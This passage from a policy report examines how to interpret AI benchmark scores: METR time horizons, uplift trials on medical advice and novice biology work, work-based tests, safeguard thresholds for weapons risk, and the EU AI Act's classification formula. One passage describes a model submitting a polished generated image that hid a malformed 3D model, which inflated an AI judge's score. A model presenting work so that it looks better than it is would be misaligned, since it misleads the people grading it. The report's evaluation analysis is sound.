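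Missing data explains part of the odd ranking. The lab had no scores for average people on the hardest tests, where they would presumably do badly. When it filled such gaps with its own estimates, most of the expert groups moved above average people, though average people still ranked higher than they should have.

The underlying problem is that people and models find different things hard, and more data wouldn't change that. Lewis illustrates this with an imagined bat scientist who reports that humans have astonishing vision but atrocious sonar. Someone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a simple question about time or space, but the same isn't true of a model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add in *We tried to automate Epoch* that test makers often calibrate benchmarks to compare new AI with older AI, not with people.

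A single scale can compare models and people reasonably well only on tasks whose order of difficulty is roughly the same for both. The lab kept the benchmarks that it judged to meet this condition. That choice partly explains why its groups fall in a sensible order, so the order is weak evidence that the scale would work for other tasks. One commenter objected that models can't have passed average people and experts, since both still have jobs. The lab replied that its result covers only accuracy on closed-ended technical tasks, which is a much narrower claim than a label like "Domain Expert level" suggests.

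### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to explain than estimated difficulty, human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, then gave the tasks to models. For each model, they fitted an S-curve like the one in the Rosetta Stone model, but with the logarithm of human time in place of estimated difficulty. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

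Suppose a hypothetical model has a time horizon of four hours, meaning it completes half of four-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. It then completes 33% of eight-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks. A user who needs it to succeed 99% of the time would be limited to tasks of about two and a half minutes. Anyone who quotes a time horizon should therefore also give the success rate.

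*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that time horizons in METR's original data for 2019 to 2025 doubled about every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year. Ho and colleagues note that growth may have sped up in 2024 to a doubling about every four months, or eightfold a year. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

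The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical, so a reported time horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere between about 4 and 23 hours. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

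The choice of people matters because the time a task takes depends on who does it. Lewis reports that METR's engineers were about ten times faster than its outside testers on tasks from maintaining METR's own code. At that ratio, a task that takes a tester two hours would take an engineer about 12 minutes.

Very long tasks are also scarce. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could already do most of METR's tasks at the time, and METR often had to guess how long the longest ones would take a person.

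Time horizons don't have equal steps either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so if progress were counted in minutes instead of doublings, that single upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything that led up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this absurd, and argues that the time people need rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them.

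A model's time horizon can also fall when the model passes more tasks. Lewis notes that editing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed lowers its time horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it reaches 50% success at a shorter task length. A regulator who relied on the time horizon alone would treat the more reliable model as less capable.

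The tasks also limit this measure, because most are software work that a program can check. METR's November update added much longer tasks and some that need more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 12-hour time horizon on checkable tasks doesn't mean that a model can do any work that takes a person 12 hours.

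### Choosing a unit for a policy statement

| Kind of statement | Suitable unit | Details to give with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model outscores a group of experts on a test | Percentage points | The test, the experts and the conditions |
| One model is ahead of another across many tests | Capability index | The interval, the edition and scores by subject |
| One country or company trails another | Months | The tests and the models compared |
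| AI can handle longer pieces of work | Time horizon | The success rate, the type of task and the people timed |

Months are a useful measure of lag because they depend only on the order of scores. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scores about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI needs only the date when a closed model first reached that score, and stretching or squeezing the scale wouldn't change that date. But a lag in months doesn't show how much the difference matters. If progress speeds up, a six-month lag covers a larger difference in capability.

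An official making a statement about acceleration should give the result on at least two scales, such as the ECI and the time horizon, and say which tests each one uses. Even if the two agree, they may share a bias. Lewis suspects that both show faster progress in 2024 partly because both moved on to harder reasoning tasks at about the same point.

None of these units supports the statement that AI is "as capable as a human expert". A minister could instead tell parliament that, in early 2026, a leading public model could complete about half of the checkable software tasks that take skilled people around 12 hours. Members could then ask how much of the work in their departments resembles those tasks.

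## Comparing test scores with performance outside the test

A health ministry wants to know whether a model would help patients make better choices, and a security agency wants to know whether it would help an attacker succeed. A benchmark score helps them only if it predicts those results, and researchers can check whether it does.

Regulators need each model's benchmark score and a measure of its results in use, such as the share of patients who go to hospital when they should. If models that score 90% on the test also succeed about 90% of the time in use, the score is a good estimate of the success rate. If models with higher scores do better in use, regulators can use the scores to rank models, even when the scores are far from the actual success rates.

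If people will use the model, measuring its effect requires an uplift study, which compares how they do with and without it, because good advice may not improve on what they would have done anyway.

### Medical advice with and without users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes an uplift study with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.) Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly gets a very bad headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best response to each scenario, using a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

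Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge. They collected 600 answers from each of the four groups.

On their own, with the full scenario in the prompt, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. People without a model chose the right response about as often as people with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

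The transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases when talking with people, compared with 95% when they had the whole scenario. People often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message contained only part of the necessary information.

The fall from 69% to about 34% happened after a model had made a correct suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were correct, so people could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

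Bean and colleagues then checked whether exam scores would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score with its users' results on each scenario. In several cases, an exam score above 80% went with a user success rate below 20%. The two sets of results were largely uncorrelated.

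As a cheaper substitute for human participants, the researchers had an AI model play the patient and talk to the medical model. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their results only weakly predicted which response real people chose, and did not predict how often real people named a relevant condition.

The study used models from 2024 and people who weren't ill, so it can't show how well patients would do with a model from late 2026. A newer model that asked better questions might draw out many of the missing symptoms. But a company claiming this would have to test the model with people, because a higher exam score is not evidence for the claim.

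### A virology test and a laboratory trial

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, aiming to make them hard for other specialists. When Götting and colleagues introduced the test in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. The benchmark gap was therefore about −22 points.

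This is alarming if the knowledge would let a beginner do a virologist's work, but the test doesn't measure whether it would. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives an AI model's results on the VCT, describes the test as measuring risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The report covers only 107 of the test's 279 questions, those that need no images, so its figures don't apply to the full test.

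*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested what beginners can do with large language models in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025 to attempt five tasks, three of which formed the core set. They were given goals but no instructions.

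Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core set (5.2%), as did five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

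The trial does not establish whether the models helped, hurt or made no difference. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut a beginner's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. So few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard approximation, a 90% chance of detecting it at success rates this low would require almost 900 participants.

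Other results suggest that the models helped a little. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

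Hong and colleagues think the VCT overstates help to beginners partly because experts write its questions in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Some of the skill is also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task where the researchers checked this.

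The trial may also understate what a more skilled user could get from the models. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. It also says little about trained biologists, who can judge a model's suggestions, or about the much stronger models of late 2026. (One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, which the researchers consulted but which had no authority over the design.)

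### Safeguards without proof of danger

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop biological weapons. The companies hadn't shown that the models would do so, but they acted because leaving out needed safeguards could do far more harm than adding unnecessary ones.

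Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its model would give a beginner serious help with an attack. If one successful attack could kill thousands of people, that chance is far too high to ignore, even though the company would be wrong to announce that the model is dangerous. An unnecessary filter, by comparison, mainly denies legitimate users some answers. A trial that can't rule out a doubling of beginners' success rates doesn't change this comparison much.

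Companies can also adjust a filter after release. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards diverted questions on certain topics to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) states that Anthropic had tuned the safeguards conservatively, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept blocking work such as virology and toxicology that could serve both research and weapons.

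Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for these risks. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) places the model between the two thresholds. Anthropic made this judgment "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards from Fable 5 on the public version.

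In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which experts used the model for difficult scientific scenarios. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for work done with Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.

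These estimates suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time, but they rest on opinions about what would have happened without it. An uplift study would measure the time saved by comparing these experts with a second group working without the model. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know which results would have led to the opposite decision, and doubts that its method would reveal a sudden jump in capability before release. A regulator could ask a company to name those results in advance. Otherwise, the company can raise the threshold after seeing the scores, even without meaning to.

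Companies can limit the downsides of a precaution by exempting people they have vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

### Tests built from paid work

For economic decisions, a natural remedy is to test models on real work instead of exam questions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced OpenAI's benchmark, whose full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. The tasks come from professionals with an average of 14 years of experience, and the benchmark compares the models' finished work with theirs. According to *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025), the best result reported by December 2025 was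 from GPT-5.2, which won or tied in 70.9% of comparisons with professionals.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses projects from the freelance market. Epoch AI's page on the index lists 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, which together were worth more than $140,000 and took professionals over 6,000 hours. The average project was therefore worth about $580 and took about 25 hours. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

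| Test | Model | Share of tasks on which the model at least equalled the professional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | GPT-5.2 | 2.5% |
| Remote Labor Index | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Remote Labor Index | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Remote Labor Index | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Remote Labor Index | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Remote Labor Index | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

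The first three Remote Labor Index scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The last three come from Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, which Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff*.

GPT-5.2 matched professionals on most of one test but almost none of the other, the Remote Labor Index, although both consist of professional work. Many Remote Labor Index projects require the model to operate design or video software, which current agents do poorly. A minister who cited either result as the share of professional work that AI can do would be badly wrong. Remote Labor Index scores have risen more than sixteenfold since GPT-5.2, so an accurate statement about them can go out of date within months.

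Even a score of 100% on these tests wouldn't show that AI can do whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the tests to correlate with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. A freelancer who redesigns a ring for the benchmark starts with a brief, a photograph and a table of measurements, whereas in ordinary work somebody first has to find out what the client wants.

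Epoch AI tried to include more of this context by testing models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather background information and meet the same standards as employees. Hong and colleagues (a different Hong from the biology trial) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65% on average. In an earlier, smaller test, an Epoch researcher found that AI failed all of his tasks. This kind of test is useful to the employer that runs it, and a government department could copy the method, but one small organisation's tasks can't represent the economy.

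Marking real work is also expensive, so an AI judge is an attractive alternative. The Center for AI Safety built one and tuned it until it agreed with human judges about earlier models. It scored newer models far too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% where people gave it 6.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 18.8% where people gave it 8.3%. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was malformed, a flaw that a judge would miss without opening the 3D file. The AI judge still ranked the models almost correctly, even though its scores were too high.

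Later versions of a work-based test may leave out the professionals. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, ahead of Muse Wonder with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. These are Elo ratings, which are based on the models' results against each other. By the usual formula, a ten-point lead means the higher-rated model would win about 51% of comparisons. The ratings can help a buyer choose a model, but they no longer show how any model compares with a professional.

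### From writing code to releasing software

A model can do a task well in real use but have a limited effect on the final product because other stages of the work cause delays. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this effect for more than 100,000 software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week one year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work on their own.

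After developers had adopted all the generations of tools, their output changed as follows:

| What the researchers counted | Increase |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 180% |
| Proposals to add changes to a project | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Software releases | 30% |

The gain shrinks at each stage because people still have to review the code, fit it into the project and decide when to release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so a large increase in one makes up for only a small decrease in the other.

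A simplified version of their model with one stage shows how strong this effect is. Let A be the amount of code and H the human effort spent on reviewing it, both starting at 1. If the two matter equally (an assumption for this example), an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

finished output = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A rises to 2.8 while H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%, and however much further A rises, the increase never exceeds 26%. Even a model that wrote perfect code instantly would add little to output unless reviewing also became faster.

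The researchers also found more new apps on four app marketplaces, but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need longer to find the good ones, and the data can't separate these explanations.

The study didn't assign AI tools at random, so a developer might have adopted one just before a busy period, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. The researchers tried to correct for this by matching people on their earlier activity and by running the same analysis on tools without AI. They couldn't measure software quality directly or see most companies' internal software. These problems make the exact figures uncertain but don't easily explain why the gain falls so much between commits and releases.

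A finance ministry that forecast growth from coding benchmark scores would probably overestimate it, at least in the short run. The forecast could improve quickly if AI also took over reviewing and testing, so the ministry should track software releases and use as well as code.

### Research results in mathematics

In mathematics, models later did things that their test scores had not shown they could do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Every problem on that test has an answer known to its author, whereas research mathematicians work on unsolved problems, often unsure whether existing methods can solve them.

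According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics by its release in September 2026. Two months later, Anthropic reported that its newest model had solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing.

"Humanity's Last Exam" correctly warned that a high score on its benchmark would not establish an ability to do research. But AI contributed to major research within the year, so an official would have been wrong to read this warning as a prediction that it wouldn't.

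Solving an open problem avoids several weaknesses of an exam score. The answer can't have leaked into the training data, because nobody had it. No human baseline is necessary, because no human had solved the problem. If someone writes the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, a wrong answer key can't distort the result.

However, evaluators can't calculate a success rate from a few solved problems without also knowing how many the models tried and failed to solve. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve the mathematical problems, so the solutions are stronger evidence of what experts can do with AI than of what AI can do alone.

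Automatic checking may also explain why AI has had such a large effect in mathematics. Once a mathematician has correctly stated a theorem in Lean, a computer can check a proof of any length. In software, people still spend time deciding whether new code is good enough to release. Medical advice has no comparable automatic check, so a breakthrough in mathematics is poor evidence that AI will soon have the same effect in a clinic.

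### Scores that are too low

A benchmark can also make a model look weaker than it would be in use, often because the evaluator gave it too few resources. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better on GDPval when they had more time to reason, more background about the task and better supporting software.

The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models it tested on the Remote Labor Index a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work, and the first revised it until the second approved it or the budget ran out. The centre found that this improved the results. Part of the rise from 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 15.8% for Fable 5 may therefore come from the set-up rather than the model. Both kinds of improvement matter to a labour ministry, because employers can use the better set-up too. Measuring how fast the models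 themselves are improving would require testing the older model again under the new conditions.

Even this set-up cost less than human work. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, while the average project was worth about $580. An employer might spend more for better work, though the centre set the limits high enough that few projects would reach them.

Most tests also run one agent, or a very small team. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model had taken 30 hours to formalize the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means translating it into a form that a computer can check. Hinchcliffe reports that roughly 1,000 agents did the work together. A benchmark that gives one agent a few hours can't measure what a thousand could do together, and a well-funded company or government could afford to run that many.

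A regulator can have reasons to adjust the same score down for one use and up for another. The model's score alone is probably too high as an estimate of how well a chatbot will work for patients, but it may be too low as an estimate of what a hostile government with skilled staff and a large computing budget could do with the model. Before adjusting the score, the regulator has to specify who would use the model and with what resources.

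### When an uplift study is worth the cost

An uplift study takes more work than a benchmark but need not be very expensive. In the medical study, Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, about £3,000 in total, though staff time would have cost much more. They collected the data online in under eight weeks, whereas the biology trial needed a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks and more than 20,000 hours of participants' time.

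Delay can be a bigger problem than money. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the biology trial was still running, and the results came out six months after the trial ended. The medical data were more than a year old at publication. A regulator could shorten the delay by requiring the results as soon as the analysis is finished, and by keeping the tasks and procedures ready to reuse with the next model.

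The case for an uplift study is strongest when the outcome depends on how people use the model and the study's result could change the decision. Both conditions hold when a health service plans to offer a chatbot to millions of patients. If people do no better with the chatbot than with a web search, the service can avoid spending money on it. Waiting a few months for the result does little harm because patients keep their existing care.

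The case for a study with human users is weaker when an AI agent would act without one. Evaluators can test whether a model can break into a computer network on its own by letting it attack a simulated network. A study is also wasteful if officials would make the same choice whatever the result. If a company would keep its biology filter even after a reassuring trial, that decision alone can't justify the trial, though the trial might help a legislature decide whether to require such filters from every developer.

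When the possible harm is severe and a decision can't wait, officials can require safeguards first and use the study to decide whether to relax them. The study then has to be large enough to justify relaxing them, which the biology trial was not. A small pilot would show how often people succeed without AI, which determines how many participants the main study needs. Measuring progress through each step gives useful information even if few people finish. Including a group thoroughly trained to use the models would bring the result closer to the worst case, which matters most for a decision about weapons.

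## Writing a benchmark score into a legal classification

An uplift study covers one model and one kind of user, and regulators can't run one for every model on the market. Lawmakers who want extra duties for the riskiest models need a cheaper way to identify them. The EU AI Act puts these models in a class called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and makes benchmarks one factor in deciding which models belong there. It doesn't specify which benchmarks or what score is high enough.

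### How a model enters the class

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model enters the class if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators establish with suitable technical methods, "including indicators and benchmarks". It also enters if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria in the Act's *Annex XIII* such as the model's size, training data, training compute, benchmark results and reach.

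Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, whatever its test scores. The Commission can change this threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, a form of secondary law, when better algorithms or hardware make the old rules outdated.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This definition compares models with other models, so outscoring human experts is neither necessary nor sufficient to qualify. When GPT-4o was among the leading models, it scored about 44% on GPQA Diamond, far below both groups of PhD-level experts. DeepSeek V4 later scored above both groups, although CAISI placed it months behind the best American models.

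This means the regulator doesn't have to test people, but also that a model's being in the class doesn't show how it compares with a chemist or a hacker.

### What the Commission had done by December 2026

Classification has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

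The rules for entering the class have developed more slowly. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from February made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but lowered the priority of the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission appears to have issued neither a new threshold nor an official set of benchmarks by early December.

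The EU amended the Act in May 2026 to deal with problems such as missing technical standards. But in October the Commission still hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the Parliament keeps up to date. The Commission instead refers developers to a Code of Practice, which it presents as a practical way to comply.

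### A formula from outside experts

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out how benchmark scores could determine whether a model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study, but it is outside advice, and its editors state that it doesn't represent the Commission's position. The study leaves open whether the method is suitable for classifying models by systemic risk.

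The regulator first chooses a set of tests. They should be widely accepted, cover general abilities and still distinguish between the leading models. The study also suggests that each test should cost no more than about $1,000 and take one person no more than about three days. These limits favour exam questions over realistic work. A full run of the Remote Labor Index, with 240 projects at $50 each, could cost $12,000, although the regulator could require only a sample.

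The study suggests six tests but uses only four in its worked example: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options), GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). It leaves out the only two that test AI agents.

Next, the regulator collects scores from many models, 33 in the example. It calculates a weight for each test using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. Models that do well on one of the four tests tend to do well on the others, so Hobbhahn and colleagues treat the sum as a measure of general capability. The sum captures 69% of the variation in the scores, so it misses nearly a third of the differences between models.

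With each score written as a fraction, the result is:

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPQA Diamond has the largest weight mainly because the models' results were closer together on it than on the other tests. The calculation adjusts for these differences in spread so that each test accounts for roughly a quarter of the total.

The regulator then picks a reference model that it considers to be on the border of the class. The study uses GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, so any model at 0.99 or above has high-impact capabilities. An invented model with 75% on MMLU-Pro, 55% on GPQA Diamond, 60% on MATH and 90% on HumanEval would be in the class:

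| Test | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.75 | 1.95 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| MATH, hardest level | 2.30 | 0.60 | 1.38 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.90 | 1.78 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 |
| Total | | | 1.66 |

To save money, developers would run the tests in stages and stop if the model did badly at an early one. The regulator would update the tests, the threshold and the instructions every six months.

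A law would need more precise numbers than these. Putting GPT-4o's own scores into the published formula gives 0.98, just under the threshold that GPT-4o is supposed to define. The shortfall is only a rounding error, but a developer whose model scored 0.98 would raise it in court.

The statistics may also be more elaborate than necessary. The study includes a simpler version that weights the four tests equally, in which GPT-4o averages 64% and the invented model averages 70%. Among the 33 models, this plain average puts the same nine at or above GPT-4o as the full formula does. Little is lost here by using the average, and legislators and judges would find it much easier to follow.

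### How reliable the line is

Hobbhahn and colleagues call their example a proof of concept with many known failures, and their data support this description. Their table gives Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, a score of 73.3% on the hardest MATH problems, slightly higher than OpenAI's o1-preview. They filled in a few missing results with statistical estimates, which may explain the figure. Since the weights come from the same table, a regulator would have to collect the data again before using the formula.

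They also checked how much the ranking of models depends on the choice of tests. Leaving out any one test reverses the order of only about 4% of model pairs, and leaving out two reverses 6% to 10%. The ranking is therefore fairly stable, at least as a rough order.

But a legal classification must also sort models close to the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94 in the example and so fell just outside the class. Getting about three more of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions right would have brought it level with GPT-4o. A model's result can easily change by three questions between runs, and averaging three runs, as the study recommends for this test, removes only some of that noise. A regulator could treat scores in a band around the threshold as undecided and test those models further.

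The formula also can't tell the regulator which models are "the most advanced". Someone has to choose the reference model first, and the formula then extends that choice to other models. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their own use of GPT-4o arbitrary and say that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. The choice makes a big difference to who is in the class:

| Reference model | Threshold | Models in the class, out of 33 | Invented model at 1.66 |
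| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 9 | In |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.78 | 6 | Out |
| o1-preview | 2.79 | 2 | Out |

### Exemption by a single low score

Under the staged procedure, the developer stops testing a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, though the study's cut-offs are only illustrative. Suppose a model would score 64% on MMLU-Pro, 80% on GPQA Diamond, 90% on MATH and 95% on HumanEval. The full formula would give it 2.98, which is higher than o1-preview's score and about three times the threshold, but the developer would have stopped after the first test and never calculated it.

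The second stage uses GPQA Diamond, with a cut-off of 40%, and MATH, with a cut-off of 45%. The wording doesn't make clear whether a model is exempt if it misses either cut-off or only if it misses both. A specialised science model, for example, could score 80% on MMLU-Pro, 90% on GPQA Diamond, 44% on MATH and 60% on HumanEval. If missing one cut-off is enough, this model is exempt because of its MATH score, even though it outscores PhD-level scientists in their own subjects. If a model has to miss both, this one continues to the last stage and enters the class with a score of 1.97.

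Models this uneven are probably rare, and the cut-offs wouldn't have exempted any of the nine models that reached the threshold in the study. A faulty test is a more likely cause of a wrong exemption. DeepSeek R1 did about as well as o1 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it scored only 49.9% on MMLU-Pro in the study because it kept reaching the limit on reply length before it had answered. Based on that score, the procedure would have exempted one of the strongest models of its time.

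Hobbhahn and colleagues point out this error, and an official could have spotted it too, because R1 got 7.1% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%. But the staged procedure would have stopped before that test. They also propose that if the regulator gets a much better result than the developer with the same method, the regulator's result should count. That rule wouldn't help if both used the same token limit.

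Testing in stages also saves a large developer little money. Six tests at $1,000 each cost $6,000, which is trivial next to the cost of training a leading model. The saving matters more to a university group with a small model, so a regulator could let small developers stop early and require all six tests from everyone else.

### A maximum of 4.90

A perfect result on all four tests gives 4.90, so no model can score higher, however capable it is. A model that gets 95% on every test scores 4.39, and one that gets 98% scores 4.70. By late 2026 the best models were already close to the maximum score on GPQA Diamond.

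This does no harm with the threshold at 0.99, since all these models are clearly in the class. It becomes a problem when the regulator raises the threshold to keep up with the frontier. A threshold of 4.5 would require an average of about 96%, and at that level a few mistakes in the answer key could decide a model's legal status.

The study's remedy is to replace saturated tests at the six-monthly update. It counts a test as saturated when the three best models are all within one percentage point of the ceiling. Under that rule, GPQA Diamond, with a top score of about 95%, would still have been in use in September 2026, by which time Vals AI had retired it. The regulator may lower the ceiling to allow for faulty questions, and would have to do so for GPQA Diamond to count as saturated.

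Replacing a test also changes the weights, the constant and the threshold. A score of 1.66 under one edition then doesn't necessarily mean the same thing under the next, and the regulator can't classify older models until they have been run on the new test. A developer that starts training a model today can't know which tests will decide the model's status a year later. It can be fairly sure only that a model close to the frontier will be in the class.

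### When the threshold rises with the frontier

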